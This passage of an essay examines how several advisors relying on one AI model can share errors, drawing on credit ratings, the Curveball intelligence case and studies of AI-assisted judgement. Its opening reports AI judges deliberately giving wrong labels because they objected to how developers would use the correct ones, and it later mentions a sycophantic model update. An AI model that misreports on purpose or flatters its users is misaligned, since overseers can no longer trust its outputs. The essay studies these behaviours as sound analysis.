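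When the prompt stated that any refusal counts as non-compliant, even an ethical one, the Claude models' error rates fell to between 7% and 23%. Several often declined to give a label at all, so the developer could at least see that something was wrong. With the original instructions and an explicit option to decline, they still gave the wrong label in 4% to 27% of calls.

Some of these errors look deliberate. In their written reasoning, several judges acknowledged that the model had refused, then chose the wrong label because they objected to how developers would use the right one. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, but the effect of reversing the consequence also suggests that the errors were deliberate. This makes the test the closest of these cases to deceptive advice from several sources at once. However, it was a simulation, with no people passing on the labels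 and no real decision at stake. Anyone could also see the refusal by reading the transcript, whereas the minister would have to check the buyer's statutes to find the missing clause.

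## How a shared error passes through human advisors to a decision

A model's wrong answer harms the minister only if analysts put it in their papers, and some won't. A customs lawyer may remember the veto clause from an earlier case, or a careful junior at the finance ministry may look up the statute. But a vote among the agencies can fail even when each has a fair chance of catching the mistake. Suppose all five agencies get the same wrong answer from the model, that the buyer's home government has no veto. If each agency independently has a 70% chance of accepting it, and any agency that rejects it gets the right answer, the majority will be wrong 84% of the time.

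| Chance that an agency accepts the model's mistake | Majority wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 84% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% |

If five agencies each have an independent 70% chance of missing the clause, at least one paper dissents 83% of the time. A minister who investigates every disagreement will therefore usually find the clause, while one who follows the majority will usually miss it. Asking more agencies widens the gap between these two approaches. With 15 agencies, the majority is wrong 95% of the time, but all 15 are wrong less than 1% of the time.

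The agencies may not accept or reject mistakes independently, though, because they will all catch an absurd answer but can all miss a plausible omission. Suppose all five accept the same 70% of the model's mistakes and reject the other 30%. When the model is wrong, the majority is then wrong 70% of the time, compared with 84% if the agencies judged independently. But all five are wrong together 70% of the time instead of 17%, and no agency's paper ever contradicts a wrong majority.

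### Whether AI help makes people's errors more alike

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this with 576 medical trainees learning to recognise lung cancer on CT scans at a Chinese teaching hospital. In the first, 336 trainees attended a lecture and then a short workshop on ten cases. For half of them, the workshop included an AI program's analysis of each scan. Everyone then judged 30 new scans as benign or malignant, and half of each workshop group had the program's help. The program outlined the suspicious spot and estimated the probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

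The researchers then grouped the trainees' answers in threes and took each group's majority verdict. They compared the accuracy of these verdicts with what three people of the same ability would achieve if they erred independently.

| When trainees had AI help | One trainee | Majority of three | Benchmark for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| In the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
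| While judging scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

Voting achieved about a third of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed when the groups had no AI, and about three quarters when they had AI help while judging the scans. Trainees who had AI only in the workshop were more accurate than those who never had it, but voting helped them least, achieving about a quarter of that improvement.

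The timing of the help still had an effect after the help ended. In the second experiment, with 240 other trainees, some had the program for the first 15 scans but not for the last 15. On those last 15, groups of three fell 2.6 points short of the benchmark, compared with 5.2 points for trainees who had never had AI. Trainees who had seen only the program's outlines and probabilities, and only in the workshop, fell 5.8 points short.

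He and colleagues suggest that trainees who compared the program's opinion with their own developed individual ways of reading a scan, whereas the workshop taught everyone to look for the same things. A simpler explanation is that the trainees' errors were already alike because some scans are hard for every beginner. Without AI, a typical mistake was shared by 47 of the other 83 trainees in the group, compared with about 27 if errors had been random. A program that gets most of the hard scans right removes many of these common mistakes. With AI help during the judging, the figure was 26, not far above the 20 expected from random errors.

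A shared tool does not always make people's errors more alike, but it can still make one kind of error more common. Trainees who had the program only while judging missed 29% of the cancers, compared with 21% for those who never had it. The trainees with the program were still more accurate overall because they raised far fewer false alarms. When the program was wrong, they agreed with it about a third of the time. If five advisors each did that independently, their majority would be wrong on 21% of the program's mistakes.

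The trainees also had an advantage that the agencies may lack, because the scan stayed on the screen beside the program's opinion and they had to look at the scan to reach a verdict. An analyst who reads the model's summary without opening the statute has nothing to compare it with. The trainees also knew that the program made mistakes, and the best performers won a cash prize. He and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to AI that writes text.

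Whether people share training or forecasts may matter as much as when they share them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examines data from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that randomly assigned some participants to the same training. Forecasters with the same training were wrong together no more often than forecasters with different training. But members of the same team, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. For groups of three, the ratio was 1.21. These comparisons account for the difficulty of each question and the accuracy of each forecaster, but the project may not have formed the teams at random.

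Agencies that consult the same model share a method if they ask it for a checklist of things to examine in a foreign takeover, and a source of information if they ask it what the buyer's statutes provide. On this evidence, asking about the statutes is more likely to give the agencies the same errors.

### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

After finding that three AI models made similar forecasting errors, Spiro looked for signs that people had adopted those errors. Study 2 used 179 questions on Metaculus that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Metaculus's community forecast is the median of its users' forecasts, with recent forecasts given more weight. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023 to see whether the community had moved towards the models' forecast.

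The community's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But forecasts also tend to move towards the truth as news arrives, and the models' forecasts were often nearer the truth. Once Spiro allowed for this, the community had moved an estimated 2.3% of the way towards the models. The 95% interval runs from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the data are compatible with either no influence or a modest one.

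The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough for an adequate test, but by the usual calculation that would raise the chance only to about 46%. Reaching 80% would take roughly 1,300 questions.

Metaculus users are also unlikely to copy a model. Their community forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, about half the best model's 0.161, so they had little reason to defer to it. If only a few users did copy, the median forecast would hardly move. Some of the later forecasts could also date from barely two months after ChatGPT's release, and the models Spiro tested came out later still. The result is therefore weak evidence about ministry staff who have used AI every day for years.

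Study 3 compared biases across five subjects, such as technology and health. Before ChatGPT, people and models overestimated the chance of events in much the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. Both were about 25 percentage points too high on technology. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people were copying the models. But the later period had only 60 questions, including six on health, and a change this large could easily be due to chance.

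Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. If so, a model's mistake would often match what an analyst already believed, and the analyst would be less likely to question it. But the correlation of 0.87 is weak evidence for Spiro's conclusion, because Spiro again measured both sets of errors against the same outcomes, which can make unrelated forecasts look alike. Spiro also reports a single set of model biases for both periods, and 199 of the study's 259 questions came from the period before ChatGPT. That alone could make the resemblance look stronger in the earlier period.

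### What unanimity is worth

Once the papers arrive, the minister can see only whether they agree. A unanimous panel looks the same whether every advisor is right or every advisor is wrong, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. If K advisors err independently and each is right with probability p on a yes-or-no question, a unanimous verdict is right with probability

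1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ).

If five advisors who are each right 80% of the time independently give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that they are right is 99.9%. This calculation does not hold for advisors who share a source.

Sasahara and colleagues also show that good, independent advisors disagree more than people might expect. If 20 of them are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two dissent on about 61% of questions. Too little disagreement can therefore be a warning that advisors share a source. Five independent agencies that are each right 80% of the time would all agree on every question in a set of ten only about once in 69,000 sets. A minister who keeps a record of past votes might notice such a run, but would have to allow for the difficulty of the questions before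 blaming a shared source, because easy questions also produce agreement.

More agreement can even make a conclusion less likely to be true. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses police identity parades, in which witnesses try to pick out a culprit from a line of people. Using error rates from earlier experiments, it has each witness pick the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if not. It then assumes that 1% of parades are biased, for instance because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

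Suppose the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before anyone testifies. If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is 94%. It falls to 88% if five agree, 59% if ten agree, and 52% if thirteen agree. In a fair parade, thirteen witnesses would almost never agree even on a guilty suspect, because each misses the culprit nearly half the time. A biased parade produces thirteen matching identifications about one time in four. So when thirteen witnesses agree, the parade was probably biased, and their agreement is almost no evidence of guilt.

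This effect, often called the paradox of unanimity, can apply to the port sale. Suppose a safe sale and a dangerous one are equally likely, and an agency working independently is right 80% of the time. On 2% of questions, a shared summary makes all five agencies report that the sale is safe, whether or not it is. If all five call the sale safe, there is a 94% chance that it is. If four call it safe and one calls it dangerous, the chance rises to 98%, because the agencies would not have disagreed if they had all copied the faulty summary.

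That reasoning fails if agencies sometimes reject the summary. Suppose each accepts it with probability 0.7, and those that reject it get the right answer. A single dissent may then come from the one agency that read the statute. The probability that the sale is safe is 99% after a unanimous vote and 97% after a vote of four to one. The minister can't interpret a lone dissent without knowing how often the agencies accept the model's answers.

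### How people weigh repeated information

Correlation neglect means treating reports that share a source as independent evidence. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people do this even when they have all the information they need to avoid it. Participants estimated an unknown number from the draws of four computers, each of which produced the true number plus a random error. In one condition, they saw four independent draws. In the other, they saw the first computer's draw and three reports that each averaged that draw with one from another computer.

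Suppose the four draws are 160, 100, 80 and 60, which average 100. The participant sees 160, 130, 120 and 110. Someone who simply averages these gets 130, because the first draw counts two and a half times as much as it should. The participant can correct this by using simple arithmetic to recover the other draws. If a report of 130 is the average of 160 and an unknown draw, that draw must be 100.

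Enke and Zimmermann scored each estimate from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for none. The median score was 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 with independent ones. When they tripled the payments for accuracy, the median with overlapping reports fell only to 0.65. Participants did not improve over ten rounds. About one in six corrected almost fully, while most of the others corrected little. The bias also persisted in a market version with 144 participants in each condition, where the medians were 0.69 and 0.04.

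Lack of ability was not the main cause. In a simpler version of the task, the median score with overlapping reports was 0. The abstract of *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports that most participants had the necessary mathematical skills, and that drawing their attention to the overlap changed their estimates a lot. This is encouraging for a minister who learns that all five agencies used one model. But the participants knew exactly how the reports overlapped, whereas a minister may not know that the agencies' papers overlap at all. Even a minister who knows can't recover five separate readings of the statutes from the finished papers.

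Discussion among decision-makers may not solve the problem. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) in which both individuals and small groups struggled with evidence that might mislead and often treated correlated signals as independent. A cabinet committee could therefore make the same mistake as a minister working alone.

Someone who controls several sources can also exploit the bias. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin consider a media owner whose readers know how reliable each outlet is but overlook the links between outlets. The owner can sway readers by coordinating what the outlets publish, and this power grows with the number of outlets. A developer or intruder who could steer a model's answers would have a similar opportunity, with the agencies in place of the outlets.

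### Advice from several AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond when several AI advisors agree. The 348 participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave their own answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

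Some participants started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. The table shows how often they kept their answer.

| Task | A single AI was wrong | Two of three AIs were wrong | All three AIs were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 49% | 60% | 21% |
| Reoffending | 73% | 75% | 42% |
| Dating | 56% | 65% | 32% |

Averaged over the tasks, about 68% of these participants gave up a correct answer when all three AIs were wrong. This is close to the acceptance rate of 0.7 in the port example, where a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time. Unanimous advice also raised people's confidence, and split advice lowered it. On the income task, average confidence went from 3.9 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 6 after unanimous advice, and from 3.5 to 3.3 after split advice.

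In panels of three, a single dissenting AI clearly helped people keep a correct answer. In panels of five, a lone dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer on two of the three tasks, but did not clearly help them keep a correct one. When the panel split three to two, people were no more accurate than before they asked it.

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. On two of the three tasks, people with three AIs were also more accurate than people with one, though five AIs brought no further gain. The habit becomes a problem when people apply it to advisors whose agreement is weaker evidence. The AIs in the experiment were simple statistical models, with explanations written by GPT-4o, and the participants were online workers making unfamiliar predictions. An experienced minister might be harder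 to sway. But the minister might also be easier to sway, because the participants knew their advice came from AI, while the minister sees papers from five agencies with separate staff and reputations.

### One source behind an intelligence estimate

One hidden source misled a group of intelligence agencies long before ministries used AI. In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, after previously judging only that it could have them. They changed their view largely because of an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological agents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between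 January 2000 and September 2001.

In 2005, a commission that investigated the failure showed how this one man came to look like several sources. The October estimate cited multiple sources for its claim about the mobile laboratories. There were three besides him, but each had supplied only one report. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, so analysts used it again that summer. Another took back his story in 2003.

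Checks that seemed separate also depended on Curveball. The DIA branch that distributed his reports saw itself as a conduit and left analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts found him credible because his accounts were detailed and technically sound. A CIA memorandum added that several allied services had also judged him credible, but they were assessing the same man. Other evidence confirmed only that some of the places he described existed and that his design would work, not that Iraq had built any laboratories. When satellite images showed a wall across the route that his trailers supposedly took, analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception.

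One CIA division chief said that a representative of the foreign service had warned him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed the warning on but thought it unimportant, because he assumed that other reporting supported the case. Anyone who believes they have several independent sources has less reason to worry about a flaw in one. Similarly, an analyst at the customs service who doubts the model's summary may let it pass, trusting the other four agencies to catch any mistake.

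The assessment of evidence found after the invasion also relied on Curveball. When he saw photographs of two captured trailers, he said some parts resembled the equipment he had described. The CIA presented the trailers as probable weapons plants, but investigators later concluded they were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA withdrew his reporting in May 2004. The National Security Archive notes that the public did not know at the time that a key part of the US case rested on a single agent whose credibility was already in serious doubt.

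Unlike Curveball, who invented a story about one subject, a model can make unrelated mistakes on many subjects without intent to deceive. His account took more than two years to become a confident estimate, as one office built on the work of another, whereas a model can give five agencies the same error in an afternoon even if they never exchange a document. Curveball's reports also carried his codename, so an official with the right access could count how many came from him. But if an analyst rewrites a model's answer in the agency's own style, there may be no sign of where it came from.

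A model's claims are often easier to check than Curveball's were. The German service would not let the CIA question him freely, and US analysts could not inspect laboratories that existed only in his account. Any agency can question its model as often as it likes. The model may only repeat its mistake, but anyone at the five agencies can also read the buyer's port statutes and find the veto clause.

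## The comparison with credit ratings

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the opinions of three credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, guided investors around the world, and many of those opinions proved wrong at the same time. The agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt and publish the result as a grade. The best grade is AAA, and any grade in the BBB range or higher counts as investment grade, which means low to moderate risk. A pension fund that owns hundreds of bonds can't study every borrower itself, so the grades save it a lot of work.

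For most of their history, the agencies mainly graded the debts of single companies. By 2006, Moody's earned more from grading newer products built from large pools of loans than from grading company bonds. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains how these products worked and why their grades were fragile.

### How risky loans became AAA securities

A bank pools thousands of mortgages and sells investors claims on the homeowners' payments. The claims come in layers. When homeowners stop paying, the bottom layer takes the losses first, and the top layer loses money only once the layers below it have nothing left. Investors in the lower layers earn more interest in return for the added risk.

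Coval and colleagues illustrate this with two bonds that each pay $1 but have a 10% chance of paying nothing. A banker pools them and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, while the senior claim fails only if both bonds fail. If the bonds fail independently, the senior claim fails 1% of the time. If they always fail together, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either bond. In general, its chance of failure is 1% plus 9% times the correlation, so a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the risk, to 1.9%, even though each bond is as safe as before. The same arithmetic gives the chance that two advisors, each wrong one time in ten, are both wrong.

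Larger pools yield more safe claims. With three independent bonds and three claims, the safest claim fails 0.1% of the time and the middle one 2.8%, so two of the three are safer than any of the bonds. Bankers could pool mediocre loans this way and turn them into mostly AAA securities. About 60% of these products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds.

Bankers then pooled the lower layers of many mortgage securities and cut this second pool into layers too. The result was a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and much of it also received a AAA grade.

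To see how errors spread through the two rounds, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and the correlation within each pool was 0.2. They cut every pool into three layers, then combined the 40 middle layers into a new pool and cut that into layers too. The table shows the grades, without plus and minus signs, that the layers would deserve if the original estimates were wrong.

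| True conditions | Top layer, first round | Middle layer, first round | Middle layer, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Correlation is 0.4 | A | BB | B |
| Correlation is 0.6 | BBB | B | C |
| Each bond's chance of default is 7.5% | AAA | B | BBB |
| Each bond's chance of default is 10% | A | CCC | Below the scale |

The second-round layer starts with the best possible grade and falls furthest. At a correlation of 0.6, its expected payments fall by 25%. The first-round top layer loses its AAA grade in three of the four cases, but its expected payments hardly change. The simulation also assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated, so it leaves out the danger created by real mortgage pools all depending on American house prices.

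### One assumption at three agencies

MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, used 87 interviews and many documents to find out how the agencies judged these CDOs. At all three agencies, one group of analysts graded the mortgage securities, then a separate group took those grades as given and assessed the CDO built from them.

The second group had to assume how strongly the securities were correlated. S&P set the correlation between securities of the same type at 0.3, and Moody's used a similar figure. (These models measure correlation differently from the two-bond example.) Fitch seems to have used 0.55 for risky mortgages, though this may not have been stricter because of how its model worked. Defaults had been so rare that the data gave little evidence of the true value. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that S&P chose 0.3 partly because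 it already used that figure for companies in the same industry.

Pooling many companies' debts spreads risk because each company has its own bad luck, such as a failed product. But the mortgage securities had already spread out local bad luck by combining loans from many regions. The remaining risk was mostly that house prices would fall nationwide, which a second round of pooling could not spread. The agencies in effect counted the same diversification twice.

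Around 2006, some analysts at one agency, out of curiosity, examined the mortgages underlying the securities and got a correlation of about 0.8. They were not responsible for rating mortgage CDOs and knew their method was crude, so they never wrote it up. An interviewee told MacKenzie that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made it unprofitable to build CDOs from the lower layers of mortgage securities.

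The agencies did examine the underlying debts when they rated a similar product, made from layers of CDOs that held company debt. A single group handled both steps and could see when the same company's debts appeared in several layers. The market for that product stayed small. A minister could check for the same kind of overlap by asking which documents each of the five papers relied on, instead of treating each paper as a separate finding.

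### Downgrades and losses

Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a preliminary staff report from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). The Commission's final report (2011) found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) counts 36,346 tranches that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which were originally rated AAA.

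A downgrade means only that a loss has become more likely. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that AAA mortgage securities had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013. They conclude that the misrating was modest and question whether it was a major cause of the crisis. AAA securities made from subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit, lost 0.42% on average, a figure quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018).

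MacKenzie's figures help explain how a banking crisis could occur when losses were small. The table compares the three-year default rates assumed in S&P's CDO software with what had happened by July 2009 to subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Original grade | Assumed default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
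| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

Very few of the first-round AAA layers defaulted, which fits Ospina and Uhlig's result. But more than half of the BBB layers did, and bankers had built many of the second-round AAA layers from these. By 2009, over 80% of the mortgage CDOs issued in 2007 had experienced an event of default as defined in their contracts, usually because the assets had lost too much value. The International Monetary Fund estimated losses on mortgage and similar CDOs at $290 billion, the largest category in its count. Ospina and Uhlig's evidence therefore supports most of the first-round AAA ratings, but not the second-round ones.

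### Two kinds of correlation

The rating models included the correlation between the loans but got it wrong. They left out the correlation between the people who relied on the grades, because predicting whether homeowners will repay doesn't require knowing how many banks will read the grades. The two correlations are easy to confuse.

Many investors and regulators relied on the same ratings. MacKenzie cites a survey in which 74% of American fund managers and 78% of European ones had to meet a minimum rating for some or all of their purchases. The survey also found more than 100 US federal laws and 50 regulations that incorporated ratings. International banking rules let banks hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. One mistaken rating could therefore mislead a pension fund, an insurer, a bank and the bank's regulator at the same time. The Commission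 concluded that large financial companies and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies to judge risk.

In the port case, the five agencies correspond to these investors, not to the loans. Each investor could have hired its own analysts, just as each agency could have read the statutes. If the investors had done so, some would probably have bought the bad securities anyway, but others would have refused, and their refusals would have been a warning.

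Investors usually expected grades from at least two rating agencies. S&P and Moody's each rated between 85% and 95% of CDOs, so at least 70% had grades from both. But the two agencies used the same two steps and nearly the same correlation, so the second grade added little information about the biggest risk. A minister who asks for papers based on two rival AI models could be in a similar position if both models learned the same mistake.

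The grades also drove out buyers who had been checking the mortgages. Buyers of BBB layers had traditionally studied the mortgages carefully because they would be among the first to lose money. CDO managers could accept lower returns than these buyers, and by 2006 CDOs were buying about 90% of newly issued BBB layers. Some managers still tried to avoid the worst lenders, but they often had less than a day to examine a security, while earlier buyers had a week. If agencies cut their legal staff because a model can summarise statutes, they may similarly lose the people most likely to notice a missing clause.

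Even people who distrusted the mortgages could trust the ratings. Traders at Morgan Stanley bet that $2 billion of BBB mortgage layers would fail. To cover the cost of the bet, they insured about $16 billion of AAA layers of CDOs against default, but those CDOs consisted largely of the same kind of BBB layers they had bet against. The traders were right about the mortgages but still lost about $9 billion.

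### Fees and favourable grades

A rival explanation is that the agencies had a financial incentive to be lenient. The bank that creates a security usually pays for its rating, so an agency that is too strict may lose the business to a competitor. Coval and colleagues quote an analyst at one agency who wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Insurance Journal (2011) also reported that a US Senate inquiry had released documents showing that Moody's and S&P failed to act on internal warnings about the mortgage market.

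*Credit Rating Crisis* also found that layers graded by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that some banks had shopped for a generous agency. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that the direct output of a rating agency's model was more accurate than the grades the agency gave after people adjusted that output. Whether the cause was fees or honest misjudgement, this is a reason not to assume that a person who edits a model's answer will improve it.

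MacKenzie doubts that fees explain the central mistake. He found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger in mortgage CDOs and ignored it for money. The assumed correlation of 0.3 could even have looked cautious, since one study of losses on American mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 had found an average correlation of 0.06. He also cites research showing that the agencies' standards for mortgage securities slipped between 2005 and 2007. After adjusting for loan quality, the research found that the share graded below AAA fell by about a fifth. That change was small compared with the error in S&P's assumptions about defaults, since actual default rates were 12 to 300 times higher than it had assumed. The Morgan Stanley trade also suggests that some professionals believed the grades.

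The two explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Fees could matter even if nobody at the agencies chose a false number. A company that earns large fees while an assumption holds has little reason to pay somebody to test it, and the analysts who found 0.8 were working outside their remit.

If fees were the main cause, the parallel with a shared AI model is weaker, because agencies with different methods could still have made the same mistake to please the same customers. Shopping for ratings can also make independent errors worse for investors than shared ones. Suppose three rating agencies are each too generous 20% of the time, and a bank publishes only the best of their three grades. If the agencies always err together, investors see an overgenerous grade 20% of the time. If they err independently, investors see one 49% of the time, because the bank has more chances to find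 a mistake in its favour. An investor who saw all three independent grades and followed the majority would be misled only 10% of the time.

Users can shop for AI answers too, and far more cheaply. If a model gives a convenient but false answer 10% of the time, independently on each attempt, an analyst who asks up to five times has a 41% chance of getting it. If the model repeats its answers, the analyst has less to choose from but can easily try a rival model. A minister who receives only the final papers would not know how many other answers the analysts had discarded.

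### What the reforms changed

After the crisis, governments tried to make investors less dependent on ratings. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules wherever possible. It also set requirements for the rating agencies' marketing, staff training and publication of their past performance. It did not require changes to state laws, many of which still refer to ratings. According to Insurance Journal, the Act did little to change the rating agencies' practice of charging the companies whose products they rate.

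The European Union's Regulation 462/2013 requires banks, insurers and funds to assess credit risk themselves rather than rely solely or mechanically on ratings. An issuer that pays for a rating of a structured product must hire at least two agencies, and for repackaged products like mortgage CDOs it must generally change agencies after four years. The regulation also set a goal of deleting references to ratings from EU law by 2020, but only if suitable alternatives existed, and EU bank capital rules still use ratings.

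Private reliance on ratings has grown since the crisis. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2022), in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, searched the documents in which bond funds tell investors what the funds may buy. In the United States, the share of funds that referred to ratings, including terms such as "investment grade", rose from 90.0% in 2010 to 94.4% in 2020. In Europe, it rose from 46.8% in 2012 to 65.8% in 2021. American funds that promised investment-grade bonds mostly kept that promise, holding 96% of their corporate bonds in that category.

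These figures don't show that fund managers have stopped thinking for themselves, since a manager can treat a minimum grade as an outer limit and still study every bond above it. What a grade forces a fund to do also depends on the wording of the fund's rules. Müller (2023), in *Credit Rating Over-Reliance in Asset Management*, examined 200 European and American fund documents to see whether a fund must sell a bond after a downgrade. If many funds had to, one agency's decision could make them sell at the same time.

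Baghai and colleagues offer three reasons for the increase. Most bond funds hold government and company debt, and the largest rating failures were in structured products, so investors may have seen little reason to lose faith in ratings. Funds also compete for customers by promising clear limits on risk, and a familiar grade is an easy way to state those limits. Finally, a common standard becomes more useful as more people adopt it, even if a better one exists. For similar reasons, agencies might keep using an AI model after a public failure if it still worked well on most questions, clients expected it, and nothing else was as convenient.

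### How close the parallel is to AI advice

The source of the rating error was easier to locate than the source of a language model's error. An analyst could change the correlation in S&P's model from 0.3 to 0.8 and see the effect on the grades. When a language model overlooks exceptions in foreign statutes, no single setting causes the error, and nobody chose the behavior. The rating error also concerned one kind of product and did most of its damage in one event, the fall in house prices. A language model's mistakes may have nothing in common, so its users may have no single risk to watch.

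The incentives differ too. A bank that sold mortgage securities paid for their grades, but the foreign company that wants the port does not pay the developer of the ministries' model. The developer's customers are the advisors, and it is tempted to please them, as OpenAI's flattering update in 2025 showed. Such a bias would mislead all five agencies in the same way only if they started with the same view. A consultant whose client wants the sale to go ahead has incentives closer to those of the credit rating agencies.

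Ratings were also far more visible. Anyone who bought a security could see which agencies had rated it, and a regulator could have counted how many banks relied on the same ratings. Yet as late as April 2006, the International Monetary Fund noted a growing belief that spreading credit risk among more investors had made the financial system more resilient. The Commission later found that policymakers "thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated". A minister usually can't tell which model an advisor used for a paper, so shared reliance is even harder to detect. But the history of ratings suggests that disclosing the shared model would not be enough unless somebody also worked out what would happen if it were wrong.

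Mortgage defaults began to rise sharply in 2006, and a new public index of subprime securities fell steeply in early 2007, months before the main wave of downgrades. Both gave investors evidence that did not come from the rating agencies. When the agencies finally lowered their ratings, many banks had to recognise their losses at about the same time. A developer can correct an AI model within days, as OpenAI did, but this does not correct the papers that analysts have already written with it or identify which ones the minister should reread. The port sale also involves no monthly payments that could reveal a problem early, so the missing clause might come to light only when the foreign government uses its veto.

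## The comparison with financial risk models, and AI in finance today

In financial markets, advice can change the outcome it predicts. If a hundred funds sell the same shares because their risk models show the shares have become dangerous, the price falls and the warning comes true. By contrast, a rating agency that misjudges a mortgage does not change whether the homeowner can pay, and the buyer's port statutes stay the same however many agencies misread them. Ratings and intelligence can also change outcomes, but less directly. A downgrade can make it harder for a company to borrow, and a leaked warning can lead a rival to change its plans.

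### Value at risk

Since the 1990s, many banks and funds have measured risk by value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare days. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. If gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the fund will lose less than $2.33 million on 99 days out of 100, so its one-day VaR at the 99% level is $2.33 million. VaR does not measure how large the loss could be on the remaining day.

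GlobalCapital's *Value-at-Risk and Market Crashes* notes that risk managers can use VaR to set trading limits. Suppose this fund's limit is $2.5 million and bad news raises the standard deviation to 1.2%. VaR rises to $2.79 million, and the fund has to sell about $10 million of shares to get back under its limit. The sale makes the fund safer and hardly affects a large market. But if 50 such funds have the same limit and use the same data, they sell about $520 million at once. If those sales raise the standard deviation to 1.5%, each fund has to sell another $18 million.

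How far this goes depends on how much new selling each sale causes. If every $1 of sales forces other funds to sell another 35 cents' worth, which forces another 12 cents' worth, and so on, the total is $1.54. If every $1 forces another 90 cents' worth instead, the total is $10. In general, if each $1 forces r more dollars of sales, the total is 1/(1 − r). When r reaches 1, the selling stops only when the funds have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive.

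### How safe investments become dangerous

The economist Avinash Persaud described this danger when most policymakers wanted banks to adopt more such risk systems. His essay *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge* (2000) argued that investors often move as a herd, and warned that stricter use of these systems and greater transparency in such a market "can turn events from bad to worse". Institutional Investor's *Mass in Motion*, which quotes the essay, explains that many banks follow the same risk guidelines, so a small rise in an asset's volatility can lead several of them to start selling.

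Persaud set out the steps two years later in a lecture, *The folly of Value-at-Risk* (2002). Fund managers have similar data on past returns and similar limits on risk, so they choose similar portfolios. At first their own purchases push prices up, which seems to confirm the choice. Then one holding falls sharply, and the managers all exceed their limits. They sell that holding and others, so investments that used to move separately start to fall together.

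This change is enough to breach a VaR limit. Suppose a fund puts $50 million into each of two currencies, and each has a daily standard deviation of 1%. If the currencies move independently, the fund's VaR is about $1.6 million. If they start to move together, it rises to $2.3 million, even though neither currency has become more volatile.

Persaud's main example is Asia. In the mid-1990s, Asian currencies offered some high returns and had moved independently of European and most American ones, so investors bought them. By the first half of 1998, they had the worst returns, the highest volatility and the highest correlation of the currencies he examined. Many investors then left emerging markets. When Argentina later defaulted, the damage spread to neighbours such as Brazil and Uruguay, but much less widely than in the Asian crisis. Persaud's explanation is that this time there was no crowd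 of investors trying to get out.

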